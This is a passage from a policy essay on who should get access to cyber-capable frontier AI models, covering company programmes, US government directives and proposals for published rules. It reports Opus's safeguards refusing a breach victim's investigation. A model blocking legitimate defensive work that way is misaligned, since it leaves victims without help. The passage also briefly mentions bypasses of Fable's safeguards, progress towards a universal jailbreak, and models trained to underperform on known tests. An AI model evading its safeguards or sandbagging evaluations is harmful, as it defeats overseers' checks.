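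IAPS illustrates the framework with four schemes. One is a small coalition of major software firms that find and fix flaws in their own code. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all fit that description, became Glasswing partners. Another scheme lets vetted researchers write exploits, much as Trusted Access for Cyber does. A third, for the most dangerous models, offers test attacks as a service. The fourth is an accelerator for firms that sell security products to the energy sector, meant to help operators who couldn't use a model themselves even if they had access.

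Much of the equipment that runs power grids and pipelines is decades old and cut off from other networks. Strict rules govern changes to it, and few operators employ AI specialists. Security vendors could build tools for them but need time to do so. The scheme would run roughly like this:

1. Government convenes working groups to find out what operators need. Suppose they choose a tool that spots unrecorded connections between a company's office network and the network controlling its machinery.
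2. An AI developer gives vendors and start-ups its model early, with higher usage limits and permission to train it further on security data. Identity checks stay light.
3. The vendors try their prototypes on simulated control systems, or on real equipment that government provides for testing.
4. Regulators let willing energy companies run pilots in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial under supervised conditions.
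5. Larger operators buy the finished tool. Security contractors run it for the small ones.

IAPS reviewed five well-known attacks on infrastructure and attributed each mostly or entirely to misconfiguration, meaning badly set-up systems rather than flaws in the software. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, the company's remote access lacked a second login step, and IAPS lists no major software flaw. Five examples can't establish how most attacks happen, but they suggest that pipeline operators may need other help more than a model that is exceptionally good at finding new flaws in code, which is mainly what Glasswing offers.

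The AI developer controls very little of this scheme. IAPS calls it largely a policy problem, so its researchers have since turned to government.

### What they want from government

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 memo for the US administration, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt credit the company programmes with helping defence but identify several limits. Access does little until someone builds the model into daily security work. Developers choose recipients without seeing classified intelligence about threats, and federal agencies and infrastructure operators appear less involved. The programmes concentrate on finding flaws, but a hospital that can't switch off its systems struggles to fix the flaws it already knows about. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. And a short list of recipients gives thieves obvious targets.

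They propose three federal initiatives.

| Initiative | Main steps | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| A federal differential access strategy | Rank the systems most in need of protection, then negotiate lasting access to leading and cheaper models for agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | The National Cyber Director, the National Security Council and the White House budget office |
| Securing the government's own software | Use AI to find and fix flaws in software that only the government is responsible for, and to check new code as programmers write it | The budget office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards body NIST |
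| Standards and systems for automated defence | Try out AI that tests federal networks by attacking them, write technical standards, and build tools that suggest other protections when an operator can't install a patch | CISA, the National Security Agency, NIST and the national laboratories |

A negotiated agreement would help organisations with no bargaining power of their own, especially if it covered future models, as the memo proposes. Most of the memo's other concrete steps would protect federal systems first. For example, CISA would extend automated test attacks to utilities and local governments only if the federal trial went well.

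Ee and Kraprayoon give more attention to the operators. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time without curing anyone, and ask for an equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use. Government would first decide whom to help. It could favour firms that serve many organisations, such as cloud and managed-security providers, or services such as water and power, whose failure would do immediate harm. Developers, vendors and operators would then turn models into usable tools and test them on digital twins, which are simulated copies of real systems. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already putting more than $40 million into similar work for hospitals. Finally, to get the tools into use, Ee and Kraprayoon want public money to place engineers inside organisations that could not afford to hire them.

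The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes helping similar groups. Its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that ranks vulnerabilities and shares fixes. A June 2026 executive order began this work by assigning it to the Treasury. CSIS also wants Congress to fund work by open-source maintainers, small businesses and local utilities, which it expects to fall behind because they lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". It sees some relief for small firms that move their data to cloud servers, where they get the same protection as large customers.

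### The defenders without staff

The shared complaint is that companies choose who gets access without a plan for the hospitals, water utilities and local governments that have nobody to operate the model. Kraprayoon co-wrote both pieces that criticise the companies directly for this, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. CSIS instead asks which sectors will fall behind without public money.

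Several reports suggest that these defenders are struggling. *States brace for AI-driven cyber attacks* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a survey in which only 22% of state security chiefs felt confident of protecting public data, down from 48% in 2022. *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat to critical sectors* (Jones, 2026) reports that state technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare. Lawmakers proposed new funding in August after cyberattacks on water systems in nine states, but experts told Teale (2026), in *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*, that the systems remained vulnerable. These problems would be worrying even without Mythos, and a better model doesn't supply the missing staff.

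In *Project Kaleidoscope*, Cleaveland (2026) makes that argument about food banks, volunteer fire departments and rural utilities, and says that free tools and AI credits won't be enough for them. She cites a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone. Completing a programme doesn't show that a utility can withstand an attack, and utilities that agree to a coach may be more motivated to begin with. Still, a coach costs much less to provide than a frontier model, and state volunteer corps and university clinics already do similar work.

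The companies have responded mostly by widening access. In June Anthropic offered states and other government agencies $100,000 in credits to test Mythos, in a group capped at 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Credits cover the price, but the agency still has to find someone who can act on the results. The June executive order also focuses on tools, telling the Homeland Security secretary to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for state and local governments, utilities and hospitals.

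Others want to change how help reaches defenders. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* proposes extending Glasswing through the federal agencies responsible for each sector, so that it reaches water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. This plan fits IAPS's categories better than an offer of credits does, because it treats small utilities as organisations to protect and doesn't expect them to become skilled users.

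### Where the argument could fail

Differential access assumes that developers can identify defenders in time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model makes the benefit to defenders narrow and dependent on a company's private choices. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts that after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. Opus's safeguards refused the work, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face was clearly the victim and was still refused, so defenders probably need clearance before an emergency. A small hospital is much less likely than a technology company to have applied for it.

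Defenders must also be able to handle the flaws the model finds. The best evidence so far is Mosk's (2026) working paper *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which compares 13 named Glasswing partners with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. That supports the strategy for large software makers. However, Mosk can't see whether customers installed the fixes. The partners are also nearly all keystone defenders, which IAPS expected to cope, so the study can't show how a water utility would fare.

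It does show one unplanned benefit to outsiders. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, now had to compete with the partners' own AI-assisted searches. A researcher who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Some human effort therefore moved to software that Mythos hadn't searched.

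The effect on attackers is harder to interpret. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited didn't change, so this isn't evidence that attackers succeeded less often. Mosk takes this pattern as a sign that the partners were finding flaws before attackers did. It is at least reassuring that the extra disclosures didn't lead to more attacks.

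Those results also come from a period when the excluded firms had much weaker models. On ExploitBench, a US government test of exploit-writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, scored 21.4. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, and CSIS reports that most assessments put China less than a year from catching up, if it hasn't already. But Ee and Kraprayoon concede that training skilled staff for critical defenders could take years. If these estimates are right, the least prepared organisations will get most of their help after the head start has ended. That would weaken the case for restricting access for their sake, but not the case for helping them.

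Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, doubts that faster digital defence is enough on its own. The operators most exposed to sabotage, in sectors such as energy, water, transport and healthcare, also have the strongest short-term incentives to stay connected, so they remain exposed however quickly they patch.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the problem of under-resourced defenders to whole countries, which may face better-equipped attackers without being able to adopt AI defences themselves. The paper argues that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence, and that someone else can revoke it. A country or hospital that builds its security around such a model keeps its advantage only as long as whoever controls the model allows access.

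## The case for government deciding who gets access

In the arrangements described so far, a company makes the final decision about who receives its model, even where government helps to rank the defenders who need it most. A third group would give that decision to the state. They argue that a model able to break into computer networks is useful for spying and war as well as crime, so choosing who may have one affects national security and relations with other countries. In their view, officials who answer to voters have a better claim to make such choices than company executives do. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in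 April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks was paraphrasing, and he blames Anthropic for the alarm that followed. Still, a government that heard something like this would be unlikely to let the company choose its own customers.

Supporters also argue that only the state holds the intelligence needed to choose well. A developer can check a passport, a business registration or a professional accreditation, but evidence that a foreign intelligence service secretly runs the applicant's firm may exist only in classified files. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt made the same complaint about the company programmes. Anthropic partly accepts the point, since it reviews applicants for its highest tier with the US government. The argument supports consulting the government more than it supports handing over the decision, because most maintainers and hospital security teams will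 not appear in any intelligence file.

Finally, only the state can bind every developer in the country at once. A company that turns away risky customers may lose them to a rival that accepts them, and a legal rule would remove that pressure. But an American rule does little about a model that a Chinese company publishes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made a simpler version of this case in October, saying Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He was speaking as head of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had set up that month to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

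By then the administration had been deciding questions of access for four months, mostly by asking companies to cooperate.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Was the developer obliged to comply? | Can the public read the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early government access to models | No | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce Department directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes, because Bloomberg published the letter |
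| 26 June | Clearance of Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations | Yes, the directive still applied to everyone else | No list of names or criteria |
| 26 June | GPT‑5.6 Sol limited to about 20 approved customers | No, OpenAI agreed to a request | No |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of the directive | The licence requirement ended | Yes, the press quoted the letter |
| By 1 August | Voluntary review framework completed | No | No |
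| September | Request to keep new models from British testers, dropped in October | No | No |

### What the June order authorises

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Besides the help for utilities and hospitals described earlier, it contains a section on releasing the most advanced models. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design a procedure with these steps:

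1. The agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber skills of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners".
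4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The order places the review of up to 30 days before the first outside partner receives the model, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The partners then have exclusive access for a period that the order doesn't limit, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

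Each step is voluntary for the developer. The section also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, releasing or distributing AI models. The White House has denied that it approves releases, and the order supports that denial. Officials cannot use the order to impose a customer list on a company, but they can agree one with a company that is willing, though that company may find it hard to distinguish agreeing to a list from having one imposed.

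The order states the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government over a partner. It doesn't require officials to publish their choices, give reasons or hear appeals. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off the list couldn't sue under it. The tests also measure only cyber skills, so a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall outside the procedure.

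The ban on mandatory licensing applies only to powers that this section might otherwise have created. It does not affect existing laws, and the Commerce Department used some of them ten days later.

### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company switched both models off for all customers that day. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-profit that wants the government's AI rules made public, Anthropic had ninety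 minutes to comply.

Americans lost access too, because the company had to be sure of complying and couldn't exclude only foreigners without knowing who was foreign. Most AI customers have never had to prove their nationality. Public chatbots don't normally verify it, and approving an organisation doesn't normally establish it for each user, since an approved American bank will also employ people from other countries.

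The department used a tool from export law called an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular items. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation on foreign military-intelligence users. Protect Democracy alleges that officials had never used this authority to control access to an AI model.

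Much of the tool's appeal is its speed. Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, told S&P Global that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Those reviews would have taken time that an emergency might not allow, but reviewers might also have noticed that the letter would shut out American defenders.

Export law also shaped who lost access. It covers transfers abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States passes controlled technology to a foreign national, so the ban included Anthropic's foreign staff. It also applied to an Indian engineer maintaining widely used software, but not to an American criminal who knew how to get round Fable's safeguards. Nationality may be a reasonable guide to the risk of espionage, but it is little help in judging the risk of ordinary crime.

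An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the more basic legal question of whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and only text crosses the border. If that text counts as an export, the department could require licences for almost any hosted AI service with foreign customers. Otherwise, the government would need another legal basis to stop ordinary foreign use. The episode didn't settle the question, because Anthropic complied and the department later backed down.

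It backed down in two stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations, which Protect Democracy says government agencies had designated "trusted partners". On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the first letter and the last.

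### Was there a good reason for it?

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard. A broad group of cybersecurity experts criticised the action. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose.

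Kessler replied that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When pressed on whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said this work belongs to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models.

Both men could be partly right, because safeguards can fail to very different degrees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so an attacker who defeated all of Fable's cyber safeguards would have something close to Mythos. Such a failure was conceivable, given the progress Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made towards a universal jailbreak. A narrower bypass might only unlock help that people could already get from other models, in which case shutting Fable down would have protected nobody. Stamos gave a specific reason to think the bypass was of this narrower kind. Kessler's answer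 establishes that officials made an assessment, but he doesn't address the comparison with other models, which is the main point of the objection.

The withdrawal doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic may have dealt with the flaw by the end of June, or officials may have decided they had overestimated it. A published summary without the technical details would have let outsiders tell which, and its absence seriously weakens the argument that the government should decide because it has better intelligence. The government may well know more than a developer does, but nobody can credit it with better judgement based on evidence it keeps secret.

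### Twenty customers for GPT‑5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers at the administration's request. The administration approved the roughly 20 customers, and OpenAI did not name them. Protect Democracy alleges, without documents to prove it, that the company and the government had negotiated a private agreement.

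OpenAI accepted the restriction on Sol but objected in principle to government choosing the customers. It said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" and expected to offer Sol more widely within weeks. It also said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking systems, and that the model fell below OpenAI's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

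The administration's defenders can reply that the restriction was short, since ordinary accounts could use Sol by 10 August, within about six weeks. But Protect Democracy points out that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and each release gives the government another chance to review the model and shape who gets it. If every model spends six weeks with a government-approved group, that group will always get the newest capabilities first, even though each restriction is short.

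It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse, since it agreed two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic, its main rival, to switch off two products. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes the directive as a reminder that the government can command what it first requests. Anthropic was in an even weaker position. The Pentagon had designated it a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. RUSI doubts that a company in this position has much leverage to refuse "voluntary" access.

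### The trusted partner list

Reports in July described the White House as choosing which organisations received new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership of the trusted partner programme may be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", and reports that the administration hasn't explained how the programme works.

The term "trusted partners" is unclear. In the executive order, it means organisations that a developer and the government select together. Protect Democracy uses it for the organisations that agencies cleared for Mythos 5, and OpenAI used it for the first customers of Sol. These may or may not be the same organisations, since the government hasn't published any of the lists.

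A place on the government's list gives a security firm the same edge over competitors as admission to a company programme, and its clients cannot tell whether it is on the list. The government therefore faces the same charge of favouritism as the developers, but lacks their commercial reason to keep customers satisfied. Protect Democracy adds that this administration has a record of using regulation to play companies off against each other. The group was suing the government at the time, so it is not a neutral source, but publishing the criteria would be the easiest way to answer its claim.

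There is a reasonable case for keeping the names private, since thieves could use them to pick targets, but that doesn't justify keeping the criteria private. Anthropic publishes what evidence it wants from applicants for each of its tiers without publishing a list of those it has approved, and the government could do the same. Other critics want an independent body to take over the list.

### The unpublished framework

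The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later, an unnamed White House official said the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. When asked why an unclassified document was staying private, the official reportedly said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

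According to a press report on 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the framework's review would leave out open models. The exemption is odd in that nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a check before release would matter most for these models. It is easier to defend while open models remain well behind at hacking, and it spares small developers a process built for large companies. But because of it, the framework can't support the claim that only government can bind every developer.

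Small and open-source developers had a different grievance. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only big companies had read the rules and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the framework published. Large developers can plan their next releases around rules that newcomers have to guess at.

Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September after four agencies failed to answer its requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) summarises the complaint that the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies involved. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need protection. This is plausible for the tests, since a developer who knew the questions could train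 a model to pass or to underperform. But the lawsuit seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access, not the tests or the thresholds.

The lawsuit also covers a second programme, GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in June and the White House announced on 14 July. Officials said it was already receiving vulnerability reports from several industries, but they named no participating company. The clearinghouse seems to depend on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress has extended that law only for short periods, which gives Congress some leverage over the clearinghouse that it lacks over the review framework.

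The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the National Cyber Director's office had declined to hand over the documents. In early December there was still no report that the government had published the framework, the list of trusted partners or the criteria for joining it. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. The White House statement on the meeting, as given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), sets dates for auditors and board committees but doesn't mention the partner list or the framework. Clayton's task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so it should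 report around the start of February 2027.

### Allies on the outside

For other countries, US government control of access leaves the decision to a foreign government. Britain's AISI had been testing new American models before their release, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities review new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies".

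A government that treats a model as a potential weapon might well want to see it before a foreign agency does, even a friendly one. But testing before release is meant to find problems while the developer can still fix them, so AISI's tests could come too late if it had to go second. The United States also stood to lose, since American developers could use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

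The White House request may not fully explain why Anthropic declined to submit its model for British testing. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the company's second such refusal in a month. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic didn't share its latest version of Mythos with AISI and gave no explanation.

In October the administration relented and let developers share unreleased models with AISI again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a lobbying campaign by Narayan, who credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the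 arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Even with the best-funded agency of its kind and a close relationship with Washington, Britain needed several weeks of diplomacy to recover its access.

Other countries have less to bargain with. The 12 June directive barred the staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, from Mythos 5 because they are foreign nationals, although it didn't affect Anthropic's older models, including Mythos Preview. The 26 June clearance covered only US organisations, so it didn't help ENISA. Indian companies had asked to join Project Glasswing, but ten days after Anthropic extended the project to India, it could no longer give Mythos 5 to an Indian engineer without a licence. Foreign defenders, who had needed to persuade only a company, now had to worry about a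 government they can't vote for.

RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards their own models or towards open ones, many of them Chinese. It cites a British group including BAE Systems and Thales UK that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, new European measures on technological sovereignty, and Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The causal claim needs some caution because some of RUSI's other examples, such as Latin America's Latam‑GPT, which Chile's president announced in February, began before the directive, and governments have several reasons to want domestic models. RUSI also doubts that these projects will bring genuine independence. But if more foreign defenders switch to open models, Washington will have less influence over how they use AI than it had when they were customers of American companies.

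### Decisions outside open politics

RUSI is mainly concerned with how governments now make these decisions. It borrows the term *securitisation* from security studies, where it means recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. Secrecy then replaces debate, disclosure and oversight. RUSI sees this in the order's classified threshold and, more directly, in the letter to Anthropic. It accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention and that there are good reasons for tiered access, but it objects that a few officials and companies are deciding in secret who may use these models, when and on what terms.

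Protect Democracy says that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review a decision they can't identify, and a company left off the list can't find out why. A government could meet most of these objections to secrecy and still decide who gets access. But the claim that access to military capabilities is a public decision depends on the public being able to hold someone responsible for it. A president who signs an order in June answers to voters in a general way, but voters can't judge a list they aren't allowed to read.

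RUSI offers the European Union as a counterexample. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts, and the articles that give it these powers are public. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Office has powers to evaluate models, not to choose who receives them. Still, it shows that a government can set out its right to inspect a powerful model in published law.

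The EU's published powers have not given it easy access to AI models. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. Companies have cooperated more with the American approach, but RUSI attributes some of this to what they stand to gain. Giving the government early access can help a developer win public contracts and keep competitors out, and each company negotiates its own terms in private. RUSI calls this risk "capture", meaning that governments can shape what the companies offer. RUSI thinks a shared standard would make it easier for companies to resist.

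## The case for published rules and an independent body

A shared standard would help companies resist government pressure and could also protect people who apply to companies or the government for access. Supporters of published rules accept that someone has to restrict dangerous models, but they object to a developer or a government office choosing recipients by criteria that nobody else can read or challenge. Some would be satisfied if companies wrote down their procedures and followed them, while others want a body outside both the companies and the White House to set the rules or make the decisions.

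### A criterion that no company could apply

When Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, it looked at how much harm an attack on each of them would do. It could have used a more political principle, democratic resilience, and given the model first to the countries and institutions that needed it to defend democratic government. This principle has some basis in existing norms. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look out for abuses that their activities might help others commit. The Guiding Principles don't mention democratic resilience, but they would plausibly cover a model that helped plotters disable a government's networks during a coup.

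Anthropic would soon have to decide which states are democratic enough to deserve early help, although political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy and find it especially hard while events are unfolding. An ally might become more authoritarian after receiving the model. If two rivals both claimed to govern a country, Anthropic would have to help one or neither, and either choice could affect who won. Russia or China might also threaten a small democracy until it shared its access.

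These decisions concern sovereignty and foreign policy. Anthropic's staff may be careful and well-meaning, but the people who would live with the results can't vote them out. Supporters of an outside body conclude that no private actor has the legitimacy to apply such a criterion.

Even a simple rule such as "first, do no harm" needs somebody to interpret it. A developer following it would offer each new model first to credible defenders of the common good and leave politics alone, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm, who is credible and whose good is the common one. Without an outside body, employees of whichever company has the best model will decide. An American company will probably think first of the firms that run infrastructure Americans use, while a citizen of a smaller country might put the national cyber agency first. India made an early complaint of this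 kind about Glasswing.

The argument is stronger against letting a company decide than for any particular replacement. An independent body would find rival claimants and backsliding allies just as hard to judge. But it could draw its authority from elected governments and give reasons that the losing side could contest. It could also avoid most of these cases by taking on a narrower job, such as checking whether a hospital's security contractor is qualified and authorised, which doesn't require ranking democracies.

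### Rules that leave the decision with the developer

The mildest remedy is for companies to write down how they decide. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, proposed this well over a year before Glasswing. They had noticed that OpenAI's safety framework spoke of restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without giving any criteria for who counted as trusted. They wanted each developer to publish a Responsible Access Policy with at least these parts:

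1. Tests of what the model can do under each kind of access, because a chat window, permission to retrain the model and a copy of its weights make different things possible.
2. An assessment of each category of user, including its goals, skill, time and resources.
3. Commitments, made in advance, about when the company will give a group a certain kind of access and when it will take that access back.

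The results would go into a grid with kinds of access on one side and groups of users on the other. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a company lets university researchers retrain a model through its interface but never gives them the weights. Kembery and Reed advise particular caution about weights because a company can't take them back.

Anthropic's October tiers do some of what the second part requires by setting out the evidence each kind of applicant must provide. The commitments are harder to secure, because a company that writes its own policy can rewrite it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that within two years the three leading developers all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises. Kembery and Reed saw a related danger that a badly run access policy could reduce the appetite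 for legislation without making access any safer.

Companies that publish policies also need to use the same words for the same things. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a vocabulary for one group of recipients, the independent evaluators who test closed models. Their paper comes from RUSI, had Google's support and draws on discussions with 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. These are some of the ratings:

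| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Access that continues after the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings, which are expert judgements, indicative. They also list precautions and say who should take them. For instance, they say developers should make credentials expire automatically, and both sides should agree how access ends. A common scale like this would also be useful to defenders. A security firm that qualifies for Anthropic's Red Team Access can't tell from that where it stands with OpenAI, because the companies define their levels differently. But the matrix doesn't cover defenders, and a shared vocabulary wouldn't change who makes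 the decisions.

The forum post *Proposal* describes a "Glasswing Standard" that would shift a little more power. The main developers and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations that get each new model two or three months early. Members would use the time to secure their own systems and would report regularly on whether they thought the model was safe to release. They would have no authority or liability at first, but their reports would build a public record from which developers and regulators could learn whose warnings to trust. Later, governments could create a formal approval process, perhaps requiring a large majority of the group to agree before a release.

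A commenter objected that the scheme would concentrate power in people who already have influence, because the organisations that count as trustworthy will be established ones or those that established ones vouch for. The proposer replied that a few months' head start is a small advantage, that developers can watch what the group does with the model, and that membership could rotate. The commenter doubted that rotation would help, because the replacements would be similar organisations with similar outlooks.

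The commenter is probably right about rotation, but the size of the advantage depends on what everyone else gets afterwards. The commenter expected the public to stay on a weakened version, as Fable first seemed to be. Anthropic has since relaxed some of Fable's limits and opened applications for Mythos, so the group's access now looks early rather than exclusive. Even a few months would matter to a security firm bidding against a member of the group.

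### What a government gatekeeper would have to publish

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) makes comparable demands of officials. She accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She tests the White House's unpublished framework by asking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

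| Question | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Published categories of capability, the standard of evidence, and the process by which the NSA's director decides |
| How long can it last? | A maximum period, release by default when it ends, and written reasons for every outcome |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published eligibility criteria for the approved organisations |
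| How can a developer challenge a decision? | A written explanation, a specified way out of any restriction, and appeal to a different authority |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly figures on models reviewed, time taken and outcomes, plus prompt notice of any restriction |

She also answers the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation need protection. American export rules for encryption have for decades published the key length, in bits, at which an exporter's obligations begin, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

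Release by default would change the balance of power more than anything else on De Mooy's list. Under the June order, a developer that agrees to a review has no assurance about what happens after the 30 days. Under De Mooy's rule, an agency that did nothing could no longer hold back the model. The obvious risk is that an understaffed agency misses a deadline and a dangerous model is released. De Mooy would let officials extend a restriction, but only if they invoked a defined legal power and stated their grounds. If the agency failed to report on its work, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress for renewal.

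Her third question affects recipients most directly, but she says the least about it. She calls the list of about 100 approved organisations industrial policy without accountability, and she expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it. But she asks officials to publish criteria without proposing any, so a published rule that favoured large contractors would meet her demand. Her scheme also gives the right of appeal to developers, so a hospital that officials left off the list could read why but could not appeal.

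### A board for pathogen data

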